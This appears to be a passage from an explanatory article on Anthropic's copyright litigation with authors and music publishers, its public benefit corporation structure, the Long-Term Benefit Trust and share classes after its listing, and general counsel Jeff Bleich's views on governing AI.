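The authors' lawyers first asked for $300 million, a fifth of the fund, then lowered their request to $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín thought even that would be a windfall for the hours they had worked. She awarded $101.6 million, 3.75 times what the hours would have cost at normal rates. She gave the three lead plaintiffs $15,000 each instead of the $50,000 requested.

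Claimants split all the money left after fees and expenses, so a low claims rate would have raised the payment for each book. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) forecast only a modest increase because participation was so high. About $1.38 billion remains after fees, past expenses and a reserve for running the settlement, or roughly $3,130 for each work claimed by April. Many authors will share this with their publishers.

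Anthropic pays in four installments, which AI Law Wiki lists as $300 million in October 2025, $300 million after final approval, $450 million by September 25, 2026 and $450 million a year later. On that schedule, $1.05 billion was due by late 2026.

### The music publishers' first suit

Universal Music, Concord and ABKCO lead the group of publishers suing Anthropic. Their first suit covers 499 songs. They allege that Anthropic infringed their copyrights by training Claude on the lyrics, and that Claude reproduced the lyrics for users. They also accuse Anthropic of removing copyright management information, such as the names of songwriters and owners.

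The claim about users is the main difference from *Bartz*. When Alsup found that training was transformative, nobody in the case had alleged that Claude gave users the authors' text. Music Business Worldwide pointed out soon after his ruling that the publishers do allege that Claude gives users their lyrics, including identical or nearly identical copies. Lyrics are short enough for a chatbot to print in full, and publishers already license them to websites. A user who gets lyrics from Claude has less reason to visit a licensed site, so the harm is easier to identify than the effect of an AI-written novel on sales of Bartz's books.

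The publishers asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would restrict Anthropic before trial. The two sides settled part of that request by agreeing that Anthropic would maintain guardrails, the measures that keep Claude from reproducing lyrics. Judge Eumi Lee approved the agreement in January 2025, and Anthropic did not admit infringement as part of it.

That March, Lee refused the rest of the request, which concerned training. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explained that she found the proposed order too broad and unnecessary to prevent irreparable harm. The publishers had argued that unlicensed training was damaging their market for licenses. In a passage quoted by Claims Journal, Lee replied that they were asking her to define that market while the "threshold question of fair use remains unsettled". The publishers' argument is circular,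 since they lose license fees only if the law requires Anthropic to have a license.

Lee also dismissed the claims that Anthropic was responsible for infringement by its users, because the publishers had not shown that any user had infringed. She let the publishers amend these claims. In October 2025, her *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) allowed the amended claims to proceed.

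### The piracy claims and the second suit

*Bartz* had meanwhile revealed that Anthropic had used pirate libraries, and the publishers believed that books of their lyrics were among the downloads. They asked to add piracy claims to their case, but Lee refused on October 8, 2025, because the publishers had failed to investigate the matter earlier, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Piracy claims can't be added to music publishers' copyright case against Anthropic*.

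After Lee refused to expand their first suit, the music publishers filed a new one in January 2026 that covers more than 20,000 songs and names Amodei and Mann as defendants alongside Anthropic. They want more than $3 billion, about the total for 20,000 songs at the statutory maximum of $150,000 each. At the price per work in the *Bartz* settlement, the total would be about $62 million. The first suit could produce no more than $75 million in statutory damages even if every infringement were willful, so Lee's refusal may have left Anthropic worse off financially.

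The second suit combines the piracy complaint that succeeded in *Bartz* with a complaint about Claude's output, which the authors never made. The publishers had to revise the suit after the Supreme Court ruled in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music* that a company is liable for contributing to someone else's infringement only if it intended to, not if it merely knew about the infringement. They redirected their contributory claim at Amodei and Mann, the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026) reported.

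That August, Anthropic asked Lee to dismiss the claims about Claude's output and about copyright management information. Its lawyers argued that the publishers had listed roughly 21,000 works without one example of an infringing output. Amodei asked her to dismiss the direct infringement claim against him, arguing that the publishers described copying only by other people. Neither motion challenged the torrenting or training claims against the company, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026).

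On November 4, 2026, Lee dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei but let the publishers amend their complaint, as Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reported. Since the motions were limited, the torrenting and training claims against the company presumably survive. They are the claims most like those that led Anthropic to settle with the authors.

### The undecided fair use question

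In the first suit, both sides have asked Lee to decide fair use without a trial. The publishers filed their motion in March 2026, and Anthropic answered with its own in April. Anthropic argues that it trained Claude on the lyrics along with billions of other works for a transformative purpose. It also argues that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear in Claude's answers, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

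If Lee accepts the argument about users, the publishers will have a harder case. They would have to treat Anthropic as a contributor to its users' infringement and, after *Cox*, prove that it intended that infringement. Anthropic could cite its guardrails as evidence that it did not. But Anthropic chose the training text and built the system that produces the lyrics, so it is hard to justify treating the user who types a question as the only one doing the copying.

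At a hearing on October 21, Lee seemed open to Anthropic's defense and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics produced by AI might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later, she called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" and said she could not get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. The category matters because a new lyric in a familiar style is much easier to defend than a copied one. Lee did not rule at the first hearing, and the fair use question apparently remained open in early December.

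A third music suit is also pending. BMG sued Anthropic in March 2026 over 493 compositions.

### Bleich's part in the cases

Bleich had little chance to affect the outcome of *Bartz*. Alsup had ruled on fair use and certified the class before Anthropic confirmed his hire on August 22, 2025. The parties disclosed their settlement in principle four days later, so they had probably negotiated most of it before he arrived. Brian Israel, the previous general counsel, more likely advised on the decision to settle. Anthropic's leaders would have had to approve a settlement that large.

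Bleich's department had to deal with Alsup's objections to the settlement in September 2025, and he was still general counsel when Martínez-Olguín gave it final approval. Her order did not mention him, but judges rarely name a company's in-house lawyers, so the omission is weak evidence about his role. Aparna Sridhar, the deputy general counsel, made Anthropic's public statement when the parties filed the terms in September 2025. She emphasized the ruling that training was fair use and described what remained as "legacy claims".

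The publishers' litigation overlaps more with his tenure. He was general counsel when Lee kept the piracy claims out of the first suit, when the publishers filed the second, and when Anthropic asked for a ruling on fair use. It is unclear how closely he supervised the outside lawyers or their arguments. Elena Leichty had replaced him by the October and November 2026 hearings.

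## Anthropic's legal form and Bleich's views on governing AI

The copyright owners could make Anthropic pay because they had rights they could enforce in court, but hardly anyone outside Anthropic can enforce its promise to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. That promise depends on its charter and on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the company's directors. Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since 2021 and announced the Trust in September 2023, almost two years before it hired Bleich, so neither is evidence of his views. Those appear mainly in an article he co-wrote while at Cruise.

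### What Delaware law requires of directors

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may take the public into account, but they need to connect their decisions to the long-term interests of shareholders. Since 2013 Delaware has also offered the public benefit corporation, whose charter names a specific public benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit with the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct.

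Anthropic's first charter listed its public benefit as the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions changed this to "the long term benefit of humanity". Willison (2026) found the change in copies that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the state. Neither wording would help a director decide whether to release a particular model.

Anthropic's legal form could matter in a takeover. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, interviewed Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, who used Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter as an example. He said the price was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run the site. Directors of a public benefit corporation have a legal basis for turning down such an offer.

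Delaware law requires Anthropic's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and its stated public benefit, but doesn't rank the three. It treats their decision as proper if they were informed, had no personal conflict of interest and did not choose something that no sensible person would approve. The directors could delay a model because it seemed dangerous, or release it because the revenue would pay for safety research, and they could probably defend either decision in court. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

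Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made this far easier. In a private company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the stock. In a listed company, they need 2 percent or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Press estimates valued Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion when it went public, according to *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026). Two percent of that is $30 billion, whereas $2 million bought about 24,000 shares at the offering price of $83.

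That still leaves out anyone harmed by Anthropic's products who doesn't own its stock. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. Most shareholders also have more reason to complain about lost profits than about neglect of humanity. A group concerned about AI safety could buy enough shares to bring a case, but it would have to show that no reasonable person would have made the directors' decision.

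### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Because the law leaves so much to the directors, it matters a great deal who chooses them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the Trust as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which pays nothing and lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who had advised Anthropic as outside counsel, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this power would grow over time to cover a majority of the board.

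The trustees do not run the company or approve its models. They influence it by choosing directors, who can replace the chief executive if they hold a majority on the board. Anthropic must also tell the Trust in advance about certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to a reading of the charter as it stood before the share offering (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*).

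Anthropic chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, which keeps investors from filling the Trust with their allies. But a complacent group of trustees could keep choosing people like themselves.

The Trust took until 2026 to get its majority. That April it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors now made up most of the board. They held four of the seven seats. The next month one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned. The Trust had not replaced him by October 7, when loops described the board:

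| Who chose them | Directors |
|---|---|
| The Trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |
| Common shareholders | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Preferred shareholders, the investors from earlier funding rounds | Yasmin Razavi |

With one seat empty, the board was split three to three for more than four months. The Trust's directors could not outvote the others, and the charter normally let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, asked in 2026 whether the Trust really elects a majority of the board and answered "Kinda." The vacancy suggests his answer was fair. The trustees had waited years for a majority, then left it unused while the company prepared to sell shares to the public.

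### What the November 2026 share offering changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. The 980 million shares in the offering came to only about 5 percent of the company, and their buyers received little power. In its registration statement, Anthropic described five classes of common stock:

| Class | Holders | Vote | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One vote per share on general matters | Yes |
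| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of all votes on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Class F is the most important addition. General matters include electing every director the Trust does not choose, so the founders now control those seats as long as they vote together. The Trust keeps its majority, but the registration statement defines this as a majority of the *authorized* seats, so a long vacancy could again leave the Trust's directors without a majority of the sitting board.

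Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also compares the arrangement with the New York Times. The Times is the closest parallel to the Trust because a family trust elects most of the company's directors. But the family owns stock and gains when the company does well, whereas Anthropic's trustees are supposed to have no such interest.

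Outside investors can't replace the board. Even if every Class A shareholder voted against a director, the founders could still elect that person with 50.1 percent of the vote, and shareholders have no vote on the directors the Trust chooses. Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some requirements for independent directors. A shareholder who thinks Anthropic is spending too much or too little on safety can sell the stock or try to sue.

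In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said the public benefit duty could lead some investors to value the stock less. If it did, the effect was too small to hurt the sale, in which Anthropic got $83 a share after suggesting a price of $70 to $78. The price is weak evidence that investors trust the structure, since they may have expected it never to cost them much.

### Who can overrule the Trust

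Critics have worried for years that the Trust's power might not survive a serious conflict with investors. When Anthropic announced the Trust, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written when the Trust chose only one of five directors, argued that the company had not shown the Trust could do anything the stockholders opposed. One reader added that Google and Amazon would be unlikely to have invested if the Trust or the employees could take Anthropic out of the race to build advanced AI.

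Legal scholars made a similar point about the investors' ability to end the Trust by supermajority, which Fortune (2026) called a "kill switch". They still considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, but did not think it had removed the conflict between mission and profit.

Anthropic replied that the Trust was an experiment and might need correcting. The required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained power, so investors would find it hardest to intervene when the trustees had the most power. Brian Israel, then general counsel, also told *Time* in 2024 that Amazon and Google held no voting shares and could not count toward the supermajority. This answered the worry about those two companies, but outsiders still could not tell how large the supermajority was or who could reach it, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement.

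The charter was less of a threat to the Trust than critics feared. As loops found, it had no provision letting other shareholders override the trustees, and converting the Trust's shares into ordinary ones required the Trust's consent. Any power to dissolve the Trust must therefore have come from the unpublished agreement.

Since the offering, the more important risk comes from inside the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the registration statement that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them, and that the Trust will take control once enough founders have left. Class E, which gives employees votes only on limited matters, was probably created for this purpose.

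This is an improvement if the danger is outside investors demanding quick profits. Founders and employees are more likely to have joined Anthropic because of its mission, and the founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. But many employees own stock that has made them rich, and they work for the founders. If the danger is that Anthropic's own leaders misjudge a risk or grow too attached to winning, the Trust should be restraining the same people who are best placed to overrule it.

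The other criticism is that the Trust may never use its powers. There is no publicly known case of the Trust or its directors stopping Anthropic from doing something it wanted to do. The Trust has mostly chosen experienced executives for the board, such as Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, and Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety, which seems right as a description of its appointments. Former executives may be good at questioning a chief executive, but they may also depend on Anthropic's own staff to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

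### Cuéllar's move from the Trust to the company

Cuéllar became a trustee in January 2026 and gave up his seat that August to join Anthropic, so he did not oversee the company while working for it. Anthropic announced that the trustees would choose his successor through their normal process.

His move still shows a weakness in how the Trust defines independence. A trustee with no shares can hope for a well-paid job at the company, which could make him less willing to confront its leaders. Cuéllar now reports to Daniela Amodei, who sits on the board he helped choose. The departures of two earlier trustees raised less concern. Jason Matheny left to avoid conflicts with his work at the research organization RAND, and Paul Christiano left to join the US government's AI Safety Institute.

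There is no evidence that Cuéllar was lenient with Anthropic as a trustee, and his career suggests he had plenty of other job options. Still, a waiting period between serving on the Trust and joining the company would have been sensible. Courts and governments often impose one because outsiders cannot know when job discussions began or whether they affected earlier decisions.

### Bleich's case for a "trust race"

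Bleich gave his fullest account of how to govern AI in the Harvard Advanced Leadership Initiative's *Tool or Trouble*. He wrote it with the philosopher Bradley Strawser while he was chief legal officer of Cruise, between 2020 and 2023. They compared AI to a hammer, which can build a house or break a skull depending on who uses it and what limits others place on its use.

Self-driving cars were their main example. They cited federal findings that attributed 90 percent of the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States to driver errors and reactions. Cars that kept getting better at avoiding collisions could save many of those lives, and could also help elderly and disabled people get around. Self-driving cars would not necessarily prevent 90 percent of the deaths, because software also makes errors. They considered the risks "manageable", a position that might be expected from the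 chief legal officer of a robotaxi company.

They discussed the risks of governments using cameras to track people, marketers using cameras to manipulate people, biased algorithms, and drivers losing their jobs. They did not discuss an AI system causing serious harm without anyone intending it. The hammer comparison makes that risk easy to miss because a hammer needs a person to wield it, and nobody was driving the Cruise robotaxi when its software made it drag a pedestrian.

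Bleich and Strawser argued that companies should write voluntary standards first, because regulators and other institutions usually take longer to understand a new technology. They thought most AI companies already knew they were in a "trust race" as well as a "tech race", and needed to earn the confidence of customers, regulators and investors before the law required it. They therefore recommended that companies adopt ethical principles, set rules for their partners and work with competitors on common standards. Bleich's clearest published advice to company lawyers when the law is unsettled is to address likely concerns early instead of waiting for a rule.

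Bleich did not want voluntary standards to replace law. He and Strawser expected governments to work with industry and human rights groups, then turn some standards into national laws and treaties once governments saw which standards companies abused. As models, they offered Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers had backed to test whether appliances were safe, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had set safety standards that other countries followed.

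The insurance model is the better argument for voluntary standards, because insurers pay when an appliance burns down a house and so have a reason to test appliances properly. The model works less well for harms that no insurer covers, such as damage to elections. The FAA is closer to an argument for regulation. Congress created it in 1958, after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, and airlines have to follow its rules.

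Voluntary standards also become harder to keep when they slow a company down. As Mowshowitz reads the registration statement, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if other companies do not, but thinks the rest of what it calls "Pacing the Frontier" would be useless unless the whole industry took part. Bleich may not share this view, but his article does not address the underlying problem that a careful company can win customers' trust and still lose the technology race to a careless one.

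Cruise did badly by the article's standard, since Quinn Emanuel faulted the company's leaders, including Bleich, for not correcting officials' mistaken beliefs about the accident.

Bleich returned to the lessons of self-driving cars in his *Scaling Laws* interview of November 18, 2025, where he and Frazier also discussed practicing law at a company developing AI. The comparison between the two industries is limited because Cruise needed state permits to operate, while Anthropic faced no similar system for releasing Claude when Bleich joined. More therefore depended on Anthropic's own standards and on lawyers willing to enforce them.

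### The Flinders center

Flinders University says its Jeff Bleich Centre for Democracy and Disruptive Technologies was established in 2019 and was "inspired and supported" by Bleich. The center studies disinformation, space and security, young people's views of democracy, and the effects of AI. In 2024, a donor whom the university does not name gave $1.5 million, which pays for visiting scholars and has helped the center expand.

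Its director, Rodrigo Praino, warns that democracies are "more fragile than people may think" and that generative AI is disrupting them in unpredictable ways. Bleich has lent his name to work on the same problem. In December 2024, he discussed how technology shapes democratic institutions, and why the center exists, on its podcast. Flinders University's *Disruption and Democracy* (2024) introduces the episode.

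The podcast calls Bleich the center's patron, but in his newsletter he describes himself as its chair. A patron usually lends a name and some support, while a chair may help decide what a center does. The difference matters more now that he represents Anthropic to foreign governments, because the center advises policymakers on the technology the company sells.
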